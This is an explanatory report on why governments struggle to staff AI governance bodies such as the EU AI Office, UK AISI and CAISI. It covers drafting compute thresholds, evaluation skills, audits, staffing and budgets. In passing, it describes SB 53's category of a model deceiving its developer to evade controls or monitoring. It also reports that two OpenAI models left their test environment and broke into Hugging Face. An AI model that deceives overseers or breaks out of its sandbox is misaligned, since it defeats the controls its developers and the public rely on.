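# The shortage of technically literate people in AI governance and policy

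## The jobs, the bodies that offer them, and what counts as a shortage

AI governance steers how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence. Its tools are laws, regulators, technical standards, government testing and voluntary agreements with developers. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The work needs technically literate people, meaning people who can judge claims about how developers train, test and deploy AI models, even if they can't build one.

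Many governments say they cannot find or keep enough technically literate people to work on AI governance and policy, but the jobs they need to fill have little in common. A ministry might need a lawyer who knows how developers train a model, while a testing institute might need someone who can find out whether a model will write a working cyberattack. A remedy that helps the ministry may not help the institute.

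### Four kinds of work

People who draft AI laws have to define a changing technology in terms that a court can apply. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts duties on the developers of "frontier models", so its drafters had to define that term. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online library of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a cut-off known as a compute threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the original run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the act applies. If the drafters had thought of training as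 a single event and counted only the original run, the act would not cover this model.

Writing the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must normally report to the state within 15 days, took similar knowledge. One kind of incident is a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The drafters excluded deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, because otherwise developers who tested their models carefully might have had more to report than those who didn't. To write these clauses, a drafter has to know that training happens in stages and that developers deliberately try to elicit deception from their own models, but doesn't have to be able to train one. The work continues after the bill passes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's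 Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone outside a company could verify that the definitions apply to it.

Legislators vote on such clauses without having written them, and they depend on advisers to tell them what has changed since the last version. In July 2025, staff of a California State Assembly committee explained to members that new amendments to SB 53 would add a revenue test of $100 million a year to the definition of a large developer. The amendments would also make developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The staff pointed out that this was only a duty to disclose, whereas an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model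 down. By September, Assembly staff were explaining further amendments, which removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered and merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The revenue test in the enacted law is $500 million. An adviser in this position needs literacy and speed more than depth, because the useful skill is spotting which changes in wording alter who must do what and explaining them plainly.

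A regulator needs a mixture of staff. The EU's AI Office, set up inside the European Commission in 2024, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The office can evaluate these models, demand information from the companies that provide them and apply sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

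The month before, the Commission had advertised for about 40 contract staff to work on enforcement. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) suggests roughly how they would investigate a possible breach. A technology specialist works on a case team with a legal officer, evaluating the model and analysing the suspected infringement. An operations specialist tracks dealings with the provider and flags inconsistencies and missed deadlines. A paralegal gathers the evidence and keeps the file.

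The jobs on that team require very different amounts of technical knowledge. For the technology specialists, the Commission listed ten kinds of expertise, including model evaluation, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), computer chips, forecasting and experiments on AI's social effects. Legal officers need a law degree, two or three years' experience in a relevant branch of law, and knowledge of the legal problems that AI raises. For paralegals, an understanding of AI is an asset but not a requirement. So a regulator can be badly short of machine-learning researchers and still fill its other posts easily.

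A government that tests AI models itself needs people with research skills. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and informs policymakers about the risks it finds. UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote that the new name, announced on 14 February 2025, better reflected its focus on risks with security implications.

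The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, as NIST notes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NASA's page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated) also cites the order, as the reason NASA changed its own vocabulary. Below, CAISI refers to the body under all three names. Its main tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*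 describes its tasks in almost the same words as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download and run it. One task was to develop exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

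How far such a finding can be trusted depends on the test. The tester has to work out whether a model that failed lacks the skill or the test didn't draw it out, and whether a model that succeeded may have cheated. Someone also has to judge whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than the noise. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI put 95 per cent confidence intervals around its estimates and used a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 per cent. Few people learn to do this work on a short course. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* for work on chemical and biological risks is addressed to research engineers and scientists, and the one for its cyber team is addressed to security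 experts and software engineers.

### What "shortage" can mean

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, has observed that people use "skills gap" to describe several different circumstances. "Shortage" can likewise mean that too few qualified people exist, that they exist but will not take the job on the terms offered, or that the government already employs them but does not use what they know.

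Suppose a government has 50 technical posts and caps the salary. A hundred people in the country are qualified, and 20 of them would work for the capped pay. The government fills 20 posts, and its recruiters truthfully report that they cannot find anyone for the other 30, even though the country has two qualified people for every post. If the government trains 50 more people and one in five of them is willing to take the job, it gains ten recruits. To fill all 30 empty posts this way, it would have to train 150 people. It could also fill them without training anyone, by raising the cap until half of the original hundred would accept.

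In one variant of the example, only 30 qualified people exist, and all of them are willing. In another, the government has filled all 50 posts, but managers have put 20 of the staff on work that needs no technical skill. The table shows how many of the 50 posts have a qualified person doing technical work.

| Starting position | Before any remedy | Train 50 more people | Raise the pay cap | Give staff the technical work |
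|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 qualified, 20 willing at the capped pay | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 30 qualified, all willing | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 hired, 20 of them on other work | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Training helps a little even where low pay causes the shortage, so it is easy to mistake for the solution. Raising pay has drawbacks too. Suppose 20 people would accept a capped salary of $100,000, but hiring 50 would require offering $150,000. Paying everyone the higher rate would raise the wage bill from $2 million to $7.5 million. That increase is about $183,000 for each of the 30 additional people, because the 20 who would have come anyway also get the raise. Paying the higher rate only to the additional 30 would save $1 million but leave colleagues on different salaries for the same job.

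Pay is also only one of the terms of a job. The AI Office's contracts last one year at first and six years at most. Candidates must be EU citizens and pass a general selection test before the European Commission can recruit them, and neither passing the test nor being interviewed guarantees an offer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the office's recruitment troubles on the bloc's bureaucracy. If that is right, a faster procedure might bring people in at the existing salary. The Commission also made the whole 2027 hiring round depend on budgets that the EU had not yet agreed. A regulator with no money for posts is short of staff even if it has no vacancies, and having more willing experts would not fix that.

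Surveys of employers are a poor guide to whether a country lacks skilled people or its employers pay too little to attract them. British officials call it a skills shortage when job applicants lack skills and a skills gap when existing employees do. In the UK government's *9 key findings from Understanding the UK AI labour market* (2021), 49 per cent of firms said that applicants' lack of technical skills had kept them from meeting their business goals, and 35 per cent said the same of their own employees. But a firm sees only the people who apply. If the salary put off the best candidates, the firm would complain of weak applicants, just as it would if those candidates did not exist.

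### Is there a general AI skills gap?

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, looked for signs of a shortage by comparing employment and wage growth across American occupations between 2015 and 2019. The reasoning is that employers competing for a group of workers that cannot grow quickly will bid up its wages. When universities and training courses keep pace with demand, employment can rise without an unusual rise in pay.

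CSET found extremely strong growth in both jobs and wages for computer and information research scientists, which it took as a likely sign that demand exceeded supply. For software developers and data scientists, it found evidence that existing routes into the occupation were working to meet demand. It found no notable gap for project managers and user-experience designers, and it stopped short of declaring an outright shortage in any occupation. Tech Brew drew a similar conclusion in the headline of its 26 April 2021 article, *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap*. In remarks that CSET reposted, the MIT economist David Autor told Tech Brew that every hot new field sets off a scramble for talent. He said that most AI tools do not take years to learn, unlike surgery and nuclear engineering, where supply lags demand by five to ten years.

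CSET's researchers later became less sure of a gap in the middle group. *U.S. AI Workforce Policy Recommendations* called the evidence for software developers and data scientists "mixed" but kept the exception for research scientists. Diana Gehlhaus, a CSET research fellow, also raised the possibility that employers were turning down capable people who had learned through online courses and coding academies. Where that happens, the shortage comes from hiring rules rather than a lack of capable people.

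The finding applies only partly to government. Rising wages are a sign of scarcity where employers are free to raise them. A ministry with a salary cap is not, so it may fail to hire a data scientist even in a country that has plenty of them. But the exception for research scientists is directly relevant to AISI and CAISI, which recruit from much the same group. Both bodies could face a shortage of qualified people as well as difficulty persuading them to take the jobs.

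The data CSET published in 2021 also end in 2019, before the boom in large language models, and its definition of the AI workforce was very broad. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, narrowed the definition to people who contribute directly to building AI systems. They trained a classifier to identify these jobs from the duties listed in job postings and ran it on American postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It identified 331,445 postings for 2025, about 0.8 per cent of that year's total. They estimated the workforce at about 519,000 people in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million under CSET's definition.

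The pool is therefore far smaller than the earlier figures suggested, and demand has grown, with the share of such postings rising again after a dip in 2023. The new figures cannot show whether supply has kept up. To estimate the workforce, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita took the share of AI development jobs among each occupation's postings and applied it to everyone employed in that occupation. Their estimate of supply therefore depends partly on demand and cannot reveal a gap between the two within an occupation. They did not examine wages or how long posts stay empty. In Britain, Gardiner & Theobald's government-commissioned *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) still recommended easier visas and more internships to address "workforce shortages".

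The later data do not disprove the 2021 finding or confirm that it holds in today's market. They also leave out most of the people who draft laws and advise legislators. For example, a lawyer who can read a model evaluation and write a sound clause about it is not among the 519,000, because that lawyer does not build AI systems.

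## What AI laws require officials to know

Job postings miss the lawyer who drafts an AI law, but the law's wording shows fairly precisely what that lawyer needs to know and what officials need to know to apply the law. If a law requires an office to evaluate models, for example, the office needs evaluators from the day the duty takes effect. The wording doesn't show whether the government has that expertise.

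### A 2024 survey of five policy documents

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared the demands in five policy documents with the technical means then available to meet or check them. The EU document was the AI Act. The US documents were the non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The Chinese documents were the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content.

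The technical means to implement or enforce these laws often did not exist. The AI Act calls for attention to bias in the data behind high-risk systems, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness against which an official could check a dataset. American and Chinese rules called for the protection of personal data, but attackers could prompt language models into revealing personal details, and nobody had a robust defence. Developers in the EU and the US had to report very large training runs to the authorities, who had no way to verify that a run was under way. Both jurisdictions also called for evaluations of the most capable models, but for many risks no evaluation existed, and it was unclear how far the results of existing evaluations could be trusted. Developers could watermark AI-generated content, but AI-generated content without a watermark was difficult to detect.

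Reuel and colleagues had much less evidence about people than about tools, and they acknowledged that there was little empirical work on how ready governments were. Their main figure came from American graduation data published in 2017: fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 per cent went to the private sector. These percentages do not measure a shortage, because a government that wanted only a handful of new PhDs a year could hire them from even that small share. They also leave out people who join government later or without a doctorate.

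Some of the gaps in tools have narrowed since 2024. Model evaluation has improved, at least for cyber capabilities, which UK AISI and CAISI now test. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities UK AISI found.

Methods for marking AI-generated content have also advanced. More than 180 organisations have signed the European Commission's code of practice on marking, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses provenance records and a watermark, and has extended the system to audio but not yet to text. Neither provenance records nor watermarks help an official faced with a fake whose maker never marked it.

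US officials no longer need the expertise to check the reports that developers owed under Executive Order 14110, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the EU, developers must still declare large training runs themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) includes the verification of such runs among its research problems.

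### Writing a compute threshold

A law that sorts products by risk depends on someone judging those risks correctly. Reuel and colleagues gave the example of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of a piece of flight-control software and classified it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny before the crashes it helped cause. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed.

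The AI Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, evaluate the model, test it adversarially and report serious incidents.

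An official can estimate the computation from two numbers. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for every token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Two of the six go on running the text through the model and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

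6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but just over a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The same model would be subject to the EU's stricter duties but not to SB 53.

An official can get even this simple formula wrong by using a model's advertised size. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion per token, the advertised size would give a result ten times too high. The correct result would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

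A drafter also has to know how developers can gain capability without adding much to the count. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and a 30-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, though it may pick up a good part of the large model's ability. Generating the text takes another 4 × 10²⁴, at about two operations per parameter per token, because the large model's parameters aren't being updated. The total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold. The drafter could also count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations that went into training the large model, but then any small company that trained on a big model's outputs would come under rules meant for the largest developers.

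Developers call text that a model writes for training "synthetic data", and they use it for much more than distillation. A recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, includes the generation of synthetic data in the count. Someone still has to decide whether discarded text counts too. A developer might generate 10 trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model, throw away the nine-tenths that contain mistakes and train on the remaining 1 trillion. Generating the whole batch took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, of which the part it kept took 8 × 10²³. If the training run itself used 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.7 × 10²⁵ with the discarded text, which is over the threshold, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ without it, which is just under. A lawyer who didn't know that developers filter their data this way would have no reason to write a clause about the discarded text.

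Later fine-tuning makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a model. If another company downloads the 400-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 40 billion tokens, it adds about 10²³ operations, or 0.3 per cent. Treating that company as the provider of a model above the threshold would require it to document a training run it never saw, but not doing so would let it remove the model's safeguards without taking on the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the dividing line at a third of the original computation, here 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing safeguards can take far less than that. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, uses the same threshold as SB 53 and, like SB 53, counts fine-tuning by the model's own developer.

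The count also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. If the 400-billion-parameter model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. The training total stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ either way. A drafter who understood this would not want to rely on the threshold alone. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, including its capabilities.

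### What the AI Office's powers demand

The AI Office has to apply these rules to companies that know far more about their models than it does. Each of the powers it has had since 2 August rests on its own article of the Act, as 高 reported: 91 for requesting documents and information, 92 for evaluating models, 93 for ordering corrections and 101 for fines. (The Act separately requires member states to staff their own authorities with people who understand AI.)

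To request documents well, staff have to know what records a developer keeps and which of them would expose a false answer. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. An official who knows how data centres work can also ask for the hardware records. If these show that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 104 days, the chips performed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider would then have to explain what the other three-quarters were for. A good lawyer could draft the request and hold the provider to the deadline, but might not know to ask for the utilisation rate.

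The office soon began to use this power. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thought they were less simple than the title suggested. His reaction is some evidence that the office can write demanding questions. Checking the answers is harder, and outsiders cannot easily see how well the office does it.

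Evaluating a model takes the same research skills that UK AISI and CAISI look for. Staff also have to decide what access to demand, because a tester who can only send prompts learns less than one who can examine the weights or switch off the safeguards. They have to judge providers' own tests too. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", so someone at the office must know the state of the art well enough to tell when a provider has fallen behind it. Mätzler also reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

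Ordering a correction calls for engineering judgement. If an evaluation shows that a model will help users write malware, the provider could retrain it to refuse, filter its outputs, limit who can use it or withdraw it. A filter may work well when the provider runs the model on its own servers, but once the weights are public, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Before it does, someone has to work out whether a milder measure would be enough.

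Imposing fines requires the least knowledge of machine learning and the most knowledge of law and accounting. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. A company facing a €600 million fine will hire its own experts to challenge the evaluation behind it. The evaluators therefore have to keep records that would stand up in court, and the lawyers have to understand the evaluation well enough to defend it.

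These powers are of little use if the office doesn't notice that something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively. That would take people who follow developers' technical publications closely and can recognise when a passage warrants a formal request.

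### The American executive order

The US government has taken on a technical task that is in some ways harder. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

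A threshold based on capability avoids most of the trouble with counting operations. A distilled model that could break into a bank's network would qualify however little computation went into it. But applying such a threshold takes far more expertise. Given accurate records, an official can check a model against the EU's figure with a calculator. To judge whether a model crosses a capability threshold, officials have to build tests, run them and decide how far to trust the scores, and they may have only 30 days with each model. They also have to replace the tests as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't distinguish between them.

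The order did little to supply the people for this. It required the government's personnel office to expand one hiring route for cybersecurity specialists but relied on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as benchmarking and what resources they would have for it.

The order also did not give a leading role to CAISI's staff, who already did similar work. Its section on testing mentions Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only as one of the bodies to consult, through NIST. Later in June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to let CAISI and the NSA work together. By July, Transformer was reporting that CAISI would probably have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards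 then under discussion. An order can thus create a need for experts in one agency while the government's existing experts work in another, and a count of experts across the whole government would not show this mismatch.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in early August produced a voluntary framework. Outsiders can't work out what skills a rulebook requires if they can't read it. Published law will tend to understate the expertise officials need where governments rely on private understandings with companies.

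### Why auditors do not remove the need

The White House has also asked companies to pay for some of the checking. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

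The accord set no dates. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates became public on 3 December, which left four weeks to hire an auditor. A company can sign a contract in that time, but the auditor may not have people who can test a frontier model. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues considered the supply of outside organisations able to do this testing underdeveloped.

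The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026, two days after the executive order, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer explains that developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

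An auditor would check whether a developer had complied with the act, for instance by publishing its safety framework. Many lawyers and accountants could learn to do that. The auditor would also have to assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which would be very hard. Under the draft, the precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. An auditor would need to estimate the probability of such harm and weigh it against benefits such as faster drug discovery. Few people could do this credibly, and two competent auditors might well reach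 different answers.

Outside audits would save the government much work. If one audit took eight specialists six months, auditing six companies once a year would take 24 person-years. If two CAISI specialists then spent a month reviewing each report, the reviews would take one more person-year. The government would need 23 fewer specialists than if it did the audits itself, but the country would need 25 instead of 24.

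The specialists still in government would have difficult jobs. Under the draft, CAISI would set the auditors' qualifications and standards of practice, write the rules on conflicts of interest, review audit results and refer cases to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke a licence. Someone who could not do an audit or at least follow one closely would struggle with most of these tasks. A developer that picks its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, so if nobody at CAISI can tell a careful report from a careless one, lenient auditors will win business from strict ones.

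Audit firms would also recruit from much the same group of people as CAISI. Reuel and colleagues noted that private auditors may be able to pay more than traditional government jobs do. Higher pay might attract people who would never have worked for the government, so more people would be available for oversight. It might equally tempt CAISI's own staff to leave, and the agency would then have fewer people to review a larger number of reports.

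Transformer judged that the draft had little chance of passing in its original form because its clause overriding state laws was too broad for most Democrats. On 23 July, its sponsors and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the broader draft. It keeps the draft's independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

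The June draft would also have required CAISI's director to report to Congress every year on any "talent or personnel gaps" that affected its work. The sponsors evidently thought a shortage was likely enough to ask about, but confirming one would require figures on CAISI's staff.

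## Staff and budgets of the British, American and EU bodies that test frontier models

UK AISI is the largest of the three bodies and CAISI is the smallest, though the US has the strongest AI developers. The table gives the latest figures for each. CAISI's entries are vague because NIST's budget table combines CAISI's staff with NIST's other AI staff.

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Annual budget |
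|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (2026) | Roughly £60–67 million, or $80–90 million (2026, estimated below) |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Some of NIST's 82 full-time-equivalent AI staff (fiscal 2026) | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) |
| AI Office | Over 140 (June 2026) | Most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit (June 2026) | €46.5 million (2025, possibly a start-up sum) |

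### How firm the staff figures are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them in technical jobs, and it now puts its technical staff at more than 100. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no other government has a larger team for research on AI safety and security. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the institute's staff at over 150, which would mean it added about 100 people in roughly six months. Many of them may not have been researchers, but growth on that scale suggests that a government with money can find recruits.

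The best public evidence of CAISI's size is Transformer's July 2026 report that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI still had about 250 people, CAISI had at most about 80.

The true number may be much lower. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts, $56.0 million and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, the year that ended in September. CAISI accounted for about $11 million of this. If it had the same share of the staff, it would have about 16 people. NIST also asked for $16.05 million to expand CAISI by 34 posts, or about $472,000 a post. At that rate, $11 million would pay for about 23 posts. Both estimates are crude and leave out contractors and anyone on loan from another agency, but they suggest that 80 is an upper limit.

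The EU figures are mostly consistent, though they look contradictory. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered a Polish MEP's question about the capacity of the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández quotes her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*: more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds". "Whom" could refer to the safety unit, which would mean at least 21 technical staff, or to the whole office, which would mean at least about 70.

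A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A few departures would explain the difference, as would a count that left out managers and assistants. The 36 staff make up only one unit, though some later accounts treat them as the EU's entire enforcement staff, which leaves out the lawyers and case handlers elsewhere in the office.

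On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, in a story published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These are probably the roughly 40 contract staff the Commission had advertised for that month. If so, few can have started before enforcement began on 2 August, and the New York Times figure suggests that the safety unit had gained hardly anyone by late September.

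In November 2025, the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems), according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 38 may be part of this earlier plan, so adding both numbers to the 140 risks counting the same posts twice. With the 38 alone, the office would have about 180 staff. Voss had counted around 85 in early 2025, about 30 of them working on the AI Act.

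### Six, eight or ten times CAISI's budget

Comparisons of the British and American budgets vary mainly because people disagree about how much CAISI gets. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The accompanying explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, makes this a maximum ("up to" $10 million). CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's budget office uses a slightly higher figure, $11.0 million.

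Transformer's total of about $15 million for CAISI includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. On that basis, it put UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. In November the Associated Press left out the loan and called CAISI's $10 million about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

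The two outlets nearly agree on UK AISI's annual budget, which is between £60 million and £67 million at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Counting the loan makes sense for estimating what CAISI can spend this year, but less so for estimating how many people it can promise a job in three years' time.

The ratio of ten is older and less well supported. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo's British figure is UK AISI's initial funding of £100 million, or about $125 million. If the ratio was based on that figure, the memo compared start-up money with an annual budget.

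The EU AI Office's €46.5 million may also be start-up funding, because Transformer compared it with the £100 million that UK AISI began with, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The office has hired many more people since.

The British lead is about to widen. In October 2026 the Chancellor promised UK AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The entry for the institute doesn't specify the period the money covers. If it were spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to between £100 million and £107 million, about 13 or 14 times CAISI's appropriation. The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which may try to hire some of the same scientists.

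CAISI is small because Congress has given it little money, so its size is limited evidence of a shortage of people. UK AISI spends roughly $320,000 to $360,000 per member of staff, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support about 30 people, even if hundreds of qualified applicants wanted the jobs. CAISI might still struggle to fill more posts if it had the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the House science committee in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more elsewhere.

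### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

The administration asked Congress for $28.0 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from $11.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The request included 34 new posts, but NIST expected the equivalent of only 25 more full-time staff in the first year, presumably because recruits would arrive throughout the year. Most of NIST's other research would shrink to pay for other priorities, with quantum science losing $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million.

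Congress has yet to decide. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but negotiations continue and temporary funding lasts only until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, so the figure is not an estimate of what CAISI needs.

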